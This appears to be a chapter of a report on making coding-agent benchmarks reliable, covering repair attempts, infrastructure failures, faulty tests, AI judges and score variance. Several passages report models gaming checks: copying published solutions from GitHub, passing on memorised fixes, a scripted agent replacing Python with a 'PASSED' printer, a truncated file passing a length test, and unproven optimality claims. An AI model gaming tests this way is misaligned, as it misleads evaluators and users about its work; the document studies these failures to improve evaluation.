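A repair can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the error message. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), models fixed 94% of planted compilation errors in Java when they received the compiler's message, and 92% when they received "simple feedback". Most of these were syntax errors, which a model may be able to fix just by rereading the code.

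### Starting again or repairing the code

An evaluator can measure how much the error information helps by comparing repairs with completely new attempts. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 12 models on 81 optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes or staff shifts. The models worked in their providers' coding agents and wrote programs that had to solve each problem with a prescribed method.

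After a failure, the model either started again from the original task or diagnosed the failed program and revised it. It based the diagnosis on the program's output and a written explanation from an AI judge that had checked the method. Both procedures continued from the same first attempt, so a lucky start could not favour one of them. New attempts succeeded 39% of the time and repairs 66%. When the judge had rejected the method and named the defect, the next repair succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. Repairs worked less well when the feedback was only that the solution was not good enough.

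The gap between 39% and 66% probably overstates the benefit for a typical model. A model that keeps failing on one task can add up to nine failed retries to the count. The benchmark's most common method error was claiming to have found the best possible solution without proving it, and Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 92 of the 96 cases. GPT-6 Luna failed 18 tasks at first. Its first new attempt solved nine of them, and its first repair solved eight.

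Extra attempts also make models harder to tell apart. First-attempt success ranged from 56.8% to 100%, but within ten attempts, nine of the 12 models solved every problem when they started again after each failure, and ten did when they repaired their code instead. The benchmark therefore also reports the share of all 81 problems solved after each number of attempts, which shows how quickly each model succeeded and keeps every failure in the average.

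The main argument for allowing only one attempt is that it tests the code a model writes without help. The result doesn't depend on how clearly the evaluator reports errors to the model, or on whether the harness suits one model better than another. But a one-attempt score gives full weight to mistakes that a user or a coding agent would quickly fix.

An evaluator can publish both scores with relatively few extra calls, since only the failed projects need another one. Code2Video-Compass made 18,972 calls across its 18 models, and one repair round would have added about 3,400, or 18%. The evaluator should also report what the extra calls cost, because a repair may involve far more text than the original prompt.

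### Separating model failures from infrastructure failures

Before asking a model to repair its code, the evaluator has to check that the code caused the failure. If a build fails because the server's disk is full, the model may rewrite a correct program and break it.

The same failure can have different causes for different models. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), three models managed companies in a simulated supply chain. When a call to a model failed, the simulation ordered no stock and recorded a broken rule, as if the model had made a bad decision. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and in eight calls to another model, Luna. The evaluator had caused Luna's failures, which stopped once it kept within its account's limit of 20 requests per minute. DeepSeek's seven failures in the next round came from its own behaviour under a fixed limit, because each time it used all 12,000 permitted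 output tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer.

A trial that ends before the model does any work is a reliable sign of an infrastructure failure. Of 746 failed trials from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, 141 ended before the agent took its first step. Another 79 did not contain enough evidence to determine the cause. This check misses some infrastructure failures, because a server can also crash halfway through a trial.

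If a benchmark calls the model once per task, the evaluator can rebuild the same files on a fresh machine without calling the model again. An import of a missing file will fail again, but a port collision or an interrupted download usually won't recur. Running the reference solution at the same time shows whether the environment works. Time-outs and memory crashes, such as those in CodingVBench and in Anthropic's memory experiment, are harder to attribute because they depend on both the code and the time or memory limit.

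Leaving out infrastructure failures is fair to the model, but leaving out too many can make the remaining trials unrepresentative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators neither credit nor blame the model for these failures but still count them. Buchanan and colleagues, for instance, had to drop about 27% of trials from their analysis of time limits. If a model lost that many trials and passed 60% of the rest, its pass rate over all trials could have been anywhere from 44% to 71%.

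When few trials are missing, how they are scored hardly matters. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, 11 of 2,073 planned runs had no score after technical failures. Counting all 11 as passes rather than failures would change the overall success rate by only half a percentage point. The study retried temporary connection errors a limited number of times, but never automatically repeated an agent's consequential actions, since a second attempt could change the outcome.

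The evaluator should set the rules for retries before seeing any results and apply them to every model. An evaluator who investigates only surprising failures will find more infrastructure errors for the models they expected to do well, and those models will get more retries.

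## When a repeatable score is still wrong

A repeatable score is valid only if it also accurately reflects the quality of the work. Suppose an evaluator has fixed the packages, build settings, renderer and limits so thoroughly that grading the same project a thousand times gives the same score each time, but one of the tests is faulty and rejects every correct program. A correct project will then get the same wrong score every time.

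SWE-bench Pro contained a task whose test expects the wrong answer. The task comes from a project called flipt and involves an operator, "is not one of", that should return true when a value is missing from a list. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, flipt's developers first made the operator behave exactly like "is one of" and later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. The reference solution presumably contains the same bug, so running it would not reveal the problem.

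Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if its tests accept every solution that satisfies the instruction and reject all others. Real tests make both kinds of error. If a model truly solves a share p of the tasks, and the tests reject a share r of its correct solutions and accept a share a of its wrong ones, its measured score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro rejects 24% of correct solutions (r) and accepts 8.5% of incorrect ones (a). The figures come from Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, and rest on 30 tasks and an AI judge's opinion of which solutions were correct. At these rates, a model that solves 80% of the tasks would score 62.5%, and one that solves 60% would score 49.0%. The better model would still lead, but by 13.5 points instead of 20.

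Test errors can reverse the ranking if they affect the two models differently. If the tests rejected 35% of the better model's correct solutions but only 10% of the weaker model's, the weaker model would lead by 57.4% to 53.7%. Faulty tests therefore harm a comparison most when they favor the way one model usually writes code.

### FrontierVideo

*FrontierVideo* (2026) controlled the environment closely and then tested its own scoring. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent has six hours to write a program that produces a video. The agent works in a container with fixed software and locked libraries, no graphics card, and no internet connection except to the model.

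The agent submits its source code and a finished video. The evaluator reruns the code instead of scoring that video, so an agent gets no credit for a video its code cannot produce. In four of the five categories, the agent tries to reproduce a reference video. Small measuring programs record the position, size, timing and movement of objects while the project runs, and the evaluator compares these values with those from the reference project.

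The evaluator has to identify each object, so most tasks in these categories come with a list of objects and their IDs, and the agent has to attach each ID to the thing it draws. The agent does not see the tolerances. If a position check gives full credit for an exact match and none at 24 pixels or more, a title that is 12 pixels off earns 50 points out of 100. A missing object scores zero on all its checks, and those zeros count toward the average.

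In the fifth category, Script Realization, the agent gets a screenplay and can choose its own design. The evaluator renders the film, and an AI model answers yes-or-no questions about it.

| Model | Overall | Visual Recreation | 3D Camerawork | Footage Editing | Motion Fusion | Script Realization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 72.9 | 60.7 | 69.0 | 26.4 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4 | 55.9 | 62.5 | 45.1 | 21.7 | 71.7 |
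| GLM 5.3 | 38.7 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 50.9 | 17.9 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.8 | 35.6 | 21.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 63.9 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 29.0 | 31.6 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 14.1 | 59.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.8 | 32.4 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 14.7 | 58.0 |
| Step 5 Preview | 26.8 | 34.1 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 12.9 | 45.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex and the other systems ran in Claude Code. Motion Fusion, which requires several things to move together, was the hardest category for every system, and none reached 50 points on any of its 20 tasks. One task called for a fireball to burst a window and send glass flying into the room, but the windows stayed intact in Claude Opus 5.5's version.

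Unlike comparing pictures, measuring objects in the running project shows what went wrong. In 3D Camerawork, where the scene is fixed and the agent programs only the camera, the five lower-ranked systems scored between 44 and 49 for camera movement but at most 1.2 on the checks that cover camera position and direction. Their cameras moved roughly as they should but pointed at the wrong things.

The method also depends on the agent following the labelling rules. Objects that earned no credit account for 80% of the points lost in Footage Editing. Some of these objects may have been visible in the film, because the figure includes runs that scored zero for breaking a submission rule. As with the entry file called `main.py`, part of a low score can come from how the project connects to the tests.

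### Scores for deliberately broken videos

FrontierVideo tested its scoring by planting faults in reference projects. In a Motion Fusion task about Apollo 11, one fault widened the main camera's view to take in twice the width and height, so everything in it appeared about half as large. The objects kept their places in the 3D scene, so most checks still passed, and the total score fell only from 100 to 95.46. The framing score fell from 100 to 21.94.

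If no other checks lost points, framing carried about 6% of the weight in this task (4.54 divided by 78.06). That low weight is defensible if the customer is an editor who can correct the camera with one line of code, but a total of 95 is misleading for someone who only watches the film. *FrontierVideo* recommends reporting the framing score next to the total, but has not yet compared its scores with human judgements.

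Two earlier controls showed larger scoring errors. In one task, the team kept the camera movement but froze every object, and the result scored 99.37 under the scoring rules of the time. In another, a project scored 100 on the source-property checks but only 56.5 when the evaluator compared its frames with the reference. The untouched starter project scored 61.5 on the same frame comparison, which suggests that the frame score was also unreliable.

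All these scores could be perfectly repeatable, and a reference solution would still get full marks. To find such faults, an evaluator has to submit known bad work and check that the score falls far enough. FrontierVideo uses blank films, frozen films and films with a single planted error. It also uses correct alternatives, because a stricter check can easily reject good work.

### Instructions and tests that disagree

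In Terminal-Bench 2.0, most of the wrong scores came from tests that rejected good work. The tests did not match the instructions in 57% of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired. In the query-optimize task, for example, the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte. This requirement was missing from the instructions, so an agent could follow them and still fail.

A maintainer can correct such a task by adding the hidden requirement to the instructions or by changing the test to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test, because more detailed instructions can give away part of the answer. For query-optimize, they added the requirement to the instructions instead. The average pass rate fell from 50.0% to 43.3%, so the change did not make the task easier.

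The repairs had a large effect on a few tasks:

| Task | What changed | Average pass rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests, time, memory, processors | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions, memory | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
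| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The two polyglot tasks are the clearest cases, because only the tests changed. Agents had already been solving these tasks without getting credit. The increases in caffe-cifar-10 and torch-tensor-parallelism may partly come from the extra memory. By a rough calculation, score changes on the first five tasks alone raised the benchmark's average score by 3.4 points. The pass rate for overfull-hbox fell because the old verifier had accepted wrong output.

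Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, and the rank correlation between the old and new order was 0.958. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places, while the two weakest agents did slightly worse than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

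The correlation of 0.958 means the old leaderboard still supported broad claims, such as that an agent near the top was far ahead of one near the bottom. But among 19 agents, this correlation corresponds to a typical move of about one and a half places. The old version was therefore much less reliable for comparing neighbours, which most arguments about leaderboards concern. Some of the movement may also be chance, since the agents ran separately on each version.

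### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to screen out problems with faulty tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faulty tests had survived the review.

The new audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.

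A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the first fault. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. OpenAI illustrates the second fault with a problem from the mathematics library SymPy. The original developers fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

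OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If those problems were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure further progress.

Some models also solved problems whose tests should have been nearly impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems. In one, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework the problem comes from. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory.

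Memorisation makes a faulty test much worse for comparisons. If a test rejects every solution that does not use an undisclosed name, all models fail it. Once one model has seen the name in its training data, it can pass by recalling it. Two models with the same programming skill can then get different scores, and the difference will appear in every run.

### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a LessWrong post argued that SWE-bench Pro was worse. Its writer had used Claude to help audit 100 random tasks and found that many tests barely checked the feature they were meant to test. One task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

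In July 2026, OpenAI largely agreed in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined these and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

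The score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's error rates, under which even a perfect model would score only 76%. Datacurve's small sample may have exaggerated the problem, or the best models may have found ways to pass faulty tests. Dan and colleagues have evidence of the latter. They found that one frontier model had copied the published solution from GitHub in 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of these tasks.

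Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that AI auditors had flagged, and a final review covered the whole set. In total, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 |
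| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Together, these are 66% of the tasks, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from the first row, which includes many small changes, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite. Without that row, 233 tasks (32%) remain, which is close to OpenAI's figure, though the two audits may not have picked the same tasks.

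The team used a different repair rule from the one for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and almost never edited a test. If a test checked behaviour that the reference solution had added, they added that behaviour to the instruction. If the test itself was faulty, they usually removed the task.

They then checked each revised instruction from the engineers' review. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new instruction alone, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Other benchmarks could copy this method. It is a better check than running the reference solution, which passes even when the instruction leaves out something essential.

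They also changed where grading takes place. The old verifier ran in the container that the agent had just used. In a test of this weakness, a scripted agent got full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", without touching the project's source code. The new version copies the agent's code changes into a fresh container and grades them there, much as FrontierVideo reruns the source code.

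Of the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. The faulty tasks had made strong models look weaker than they were. Part of the increase in scores may also come from the more detailed instructions, which give models information they previously had to work out.

The repair could favour some models over others. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by examining the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to notice tests that reject these models' correct solutions than tests that reject other models' correct solutions. This check flagged 54 tasks, and only about 16 tasks separate Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. However, the main version of GPT-5.6 ranked only sixth, so having its failures examined did not guarantee a model a high rank.

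### Tests that accept wrong work

Audits that start from failures tend to miss tests that are too easy to pass. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at passing solutions instead. An AI agent reads the task's instruction and the solution, looks for a requirement that the solution may violate, and writes a new test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the model's solution fails it, and a second AI agent agrees that the instruction requires the behaviour it checks.

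Across five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) failed at least one such test. The share of all attempts that counted as solved fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, a model's compressed file had to be smaller than a standard version. The model cut off the end of the file, which made it unreadable, but it still passed because the official test compared only the lengths.

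The 34.4% includes much milder faults that many users would never notice, such as a list operation that fails only when someone assigns a list to a reversed copy of itself. The corrected score of 33.2% is also not the true success rate, because Yao and colleagues did not check whether the official tests had rejected correct solutions. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss, because each rejected solution fails a specific test that anyone can run.

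Passing solutions can also have flaws that tests don't catch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed pull requests (PRs) that had passed the tests. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt this, since a maintainer might well accept a fix that uses a different function name.

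Even a high score on a demanding task can be weak evidence. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to write software that simulates flowing liquids. A 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything, by using the exact formulas that the task description gave for the test cases. The three strongest models did write real simulations, but they would have received the same marks for copying the formulas. The project also found 28 faults in its verifiers, 24 of which caused them to reject correct work.

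Grading by a fixed program makes a score repeatable but not necessarily correct. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where each task has its own grading program, the programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One program checked lists of genes but did not penalise wrong entries, so an agent could add any number of them without lowering its score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 did better, with six of 66 tasks accepting corrupted output.

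### AI judges of rendered output

Tests can measure where a title appears in a video, but not whether the video is engaging. Benchmarks of visual work therefore often use an AI model as a judge, but the judge can be unreliable. *Veritas* found that the AI judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected a correct answer in 47 tasks because the wording was different.

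The judge in Code2Video-Compass, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is far more consistent. Chen and colleagues had it score 300 videos three times each. Three people also rated 200 of the videos.

| Comparison | Instruction following | Video quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with itself | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Human raters with each other | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Judge with human raters | 0.796 | 0.783 |

The first two rows use intraclass correlation, which is 1 if repeated ratings are identical. The last row uses ordinary correlation.

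The 0.983 is little evidence that the judge is right. A judge that scored videos only by their length would give the same scores every time. More realistically, a judge might consistently rate busy animation higher than people do. Averaging repeated runs would not remove the advantage this gives to a model that tends to write busy videos. The judge in Code2Video-Compass is already so consistent that running it more often would bring its scores hardly any closer to the human ratings.

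The 0.796 is more informative. Human raters also disagree with each other, and by a rough calculation from their agreement, one additional person's ratings would correlate at about 0.81 with the average of the three. For instruction following, the judge is therefore about as good as a single human rater, and it can score thousands of videos.

A judge can correlate highly with people because it reliably separates terrible videos from good ones, even if it can't tell which of two good videos is better. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by only 0.01 points in overall video quality, and the judge's correlation with people is no reason to trust a difference that small.

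Using several AI judges may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.8-Max and MiMo-V2.6-Pro score the same 200 videos. Correlations between pairs of judges on instruction following ranged from 0.812 to 0.893, so every pair agreed more closely than Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with people. Noise in the human ratings explains part of this, but the models may also share biases that people don't have. All three judges were also among the 18 models in the benchmark, and a model may give higher scores to work in its own style. Chen and colleagues report the agreement between judges but not the ranking each would produce.

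FrontierVideo avoids the last problem in Script Realization, because its judge is Gemini 4 Argon and none of the seven systems uses a Gemini model. However, it has not yet compared the judge's scores with people's. Every system scored higher in this category than its average in the other four, and the ranking in this category had a correlation of only 0.43 with the ranking in the others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked third with the judge and sixth on the measured objects. It may be better at working from a screenplay than at copying a film, or the judge may be too generous to it.

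The team plans to have people answer the same yes-or-no questions as the judge. Some of the films will have missing objects, wrong timing or frozen motion, so the team can check whether the judge notices known faults.

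## What variation remains and how many runs a comparison needs

Even when an evaluator has corrected every faulty test and kept every package, setting and limit the same, a model will usually get a slightly different score on the next run. Writing each result as a sum of separate effects makes it easier to judge a gap between two models.

### A score as a sum of effects

Take one model's result on one task in one environment, where the environment is everything around the model, including the container, the limits and the harness.

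result = average + model + task + environment + model-by-environment interaction + chance

The model effect is how far a model lies above or below the average across all environments. The task effect is the task's difficulty. The environment effect is a change that is the same for every model, for example if extra memory raises all scores by two points. The interaction is the advantage an environment gives one particular model. Chance is the variation from trial to trial. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits scores in much the same way, into effects of the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs.

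If models A and B do the same tasks in the same environment, subtracting one score from the other gives

A − B = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + chance

The task and environment effects cancel, but the interactions do not. Here are some invented scores:

| | Tight memory | Generous memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Model B | 55 | 65 | 60 |
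| A's lead | 5 | −3 | 1 |

Fixing the environment removes noise but can leave a constant bias towards one model. Suppose model A is one point better averaged over both environments but five points better under tight memory, because the interaction between model and environment adds four points. An evaluator who always uses the tight limit will keep finding a lead of about five points, however many trials they run. A real example is the task bn-fit-modify, where tight memory stops models that begin by installing large libraries.

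### How large the interaction is

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in three harnesses, running each combination twice on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models were never more than five points apart within one harness. Most of that gain is common to all three models, so it cancels out when they are compared in the same harness.

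They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. For any pair of models, either all three harnesses give the same order or they split two to one, and a split counts as two reversals, so three pairs can produce at most six. If the models were equally good and each harness ranked them at random, all six reversals would still occur 47% of the time (17 of 36 cases).

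Liu and Han (2026) dealt with this problem in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by also rerunning agents with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run. Switching the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best.

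Some combinations of model and harness did have a large effect, however. These are the first-run pass rates of two Qwen models on a larger set of 445 tasks:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% |
| Lead of Qwen3.8-27B | 8.5 points | 7.8 points | 3.5 points |

The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code asks a model that reaches the limit to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's trials ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, though chance could explain that gain (p = 0.076). A benchmark that ran every model in OpenCode would shrink the gap between the two Qwen models by more than half, even though it treated them identically.

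### The 60,000-run study

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary by chance. They ran three open models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 trials in total.

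The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Devstral-2 at temperature 0 had the widest gap, with scores from 60.6% to 66.6%. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so it is not a margin of error. The standard deviation, which measures how far a single run typically falls from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by three points or more about 16% of the time.

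Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. The standard deviations were then between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and three of the six exceeded 1.5. In theory, a model at temperature 0 always picks the most probable next token, so every run should be the same. In practice, computers round numbers as they calculate the probabilities, and the order of the additions affects the rounding:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

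0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The order in which the model's calculations add numbers can change with the hardware and with how many requests the server is processing together, and a different order can change the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different text, so the runs can become more different as they go on. Tools can add to the variation, for instance when a command takes longer in one run.

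In one task from the web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

Temperature 0 can also make a comparison less fair. In the team's own harness, nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 hardly changed (63.5% and 63.8%). Setting both models to 0 therefore widened Devstral-2's lead from 32 to 43 points. The choice of harness mattered even more. Devstral-2 led Qwen3-32B by 47 points in nano-agent and by 11 in the other harness, R2E-Gym.

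These models are old, and newer ones may vary somewhat less between runs. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, between 6% and 8% of the outcomes changed. By a rough calculation, that corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.9 points per run.

Graded scores can be even steadier. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark about organising scattered information, reports three identical runs of GPT-5.6 Terra on 150 tasks. Each task's score changed by an average of 5.9 points between two runs, but the overall scores were within 0.4 points of each other because most of the changes cancelled out.

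When a comparison uses only one task, random differences between runs can't average out across tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had coding agents build programs that predict late flights. The larger of two models did better on average, by 7.1 standard errors, so its advantage was almost certainly real. Someone who compared one run of each would still have picked the smaller model 28% of the time.

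### What intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, suggest reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) next to a model's accuracy. Applied to repeated trials, it is

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between trials of the same task)

An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest has an ICC of 1, while an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has an ICC of 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but a single trial per task gives much more reliable information about the first agent.

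The team mostly used 64 trials per question. On FRAMES, where models combine facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. On GAIA, a set of questions for assistants that use tools, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.63 on the hardest questions, which the team interprets as better consistency.

The variances suggest otherwise:

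| Hardest GAIA questions | Accuracy | Variance between tasks | Variance between trials | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

GPT-5's variance between trials, calculated here from the other published figures, was about twice GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had a low ICC because it failed almost every question, so its scores differed little between tasks. The ICC is useful for comparing the consistency of two agents with similar accuracy on the same tasks. To plan the number of trials, an evaluator needs the variance between trials itself.

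### A two-point lead on 500 tasks

Suppose two models each attempt the same 500 tasks once. They both pass or both fail 450 of them, so those tasks can't be used to tell which model is better. Of the other 50, model A solves 30 and model B solves 20, so A leads by ten tasks, or two percentage points.

If d is the share of tasks on which the models disagree, D is the lead and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the lead is

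√((d − D²) / n) = √((0.10 − 0.02²) / 500) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from −0.8 to 4.8 points. The lead is therefore within chance. Fifty coin tosses would produce a split of 30 to 20 or worse, in either direction, about 20% of the time.

The calculation relies on both models having done the same tasks. If each had solved about 80% of a different set of 500, the standard error would be 2.5 points, because one model might have had an easier set. In *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in conversation with simulated users, average scores varied almost four times as much between the 72 tasks as between the 11 agents.

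A disagreement of 10% is fairly low. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of one model's lead over another is usually about the same as that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, this is 1.8 points. At the 26% disagreement that Liu and Han found on hard tasks, the standard error of the lead would be 2.3 points.

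### More trials or more tasks

Two models can disagree on a task because it suits one of them better, or because one of them happened to be lucky. More trials reduce only the second kind of disagreement. Suppose that rerunning either model changes 7% of its outcomes, as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Chance then accounts for 0.07 of the 0.10 in the example, and lasting differences between the models for the other 0.03. With n tasks and T trials per task, the standard error is approximately

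√(0.03/n + 0.07/(nT))

| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.41 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.94 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.86 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | – | 0.77 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 point |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.63 points |

With five trials per task, a two-point lead would just exceed what chance normally produces. Further trials on the same tasks add little. Detecting a true two-point lead four times out of five requires a standard error of about 0.71 points or less, which is impossible with these 500 tasks, however many trials are run. One trial on each of about 2,000 tasks would be enough. Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude that a fixed total number of trials is best spread over as many tasks as possible.

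Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point improvement four times out of five, and 36 are enough to detect a one-point improvement. They treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so nine runs can show that agent A solves more of these particular tasks than agent B. To conclude that A is better at fixing software in general, an evaluator also has to allow for the possibility that B would do better on another 500 tasks.

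Extra trials are often the only practical option, because new tasks need working environments and sound tests. More trials can still help a lot, since Wang found that chance in the models' answers usually contributes more to the error than the choice of questions. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, for a typical pair of models at around 50% accuracy, a lead must be eight points to be significant with one attempt per problem, but only two to four points after averaging many attempts.

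Another option is to get more information from each trial. On the same tasks in *UserSWE*, a graded score separated 17 of the 55 pairs of agents, while counting only solved tasks separated five. A finer score helps only if it measures the right thing. In FrontierVideo, for example, a frozen film scored 99.37.

Running more trials or adding more tasks does not reduce the interaction between model and environment. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this interaction matters on nine AI agent benchmarks, using a measure of reliability that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking contains no noise. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. An unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

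The remaining error shrinks only if the evaluator tests the models in more harnesses. Most of the nine benchmarks had just two harnesses, so the exact figures are very uncertain, but the limit itself follows from the arithmetic. Even adding a second harness helps the evaluator check whether the models still rank in the same order.

### What a report has to publish

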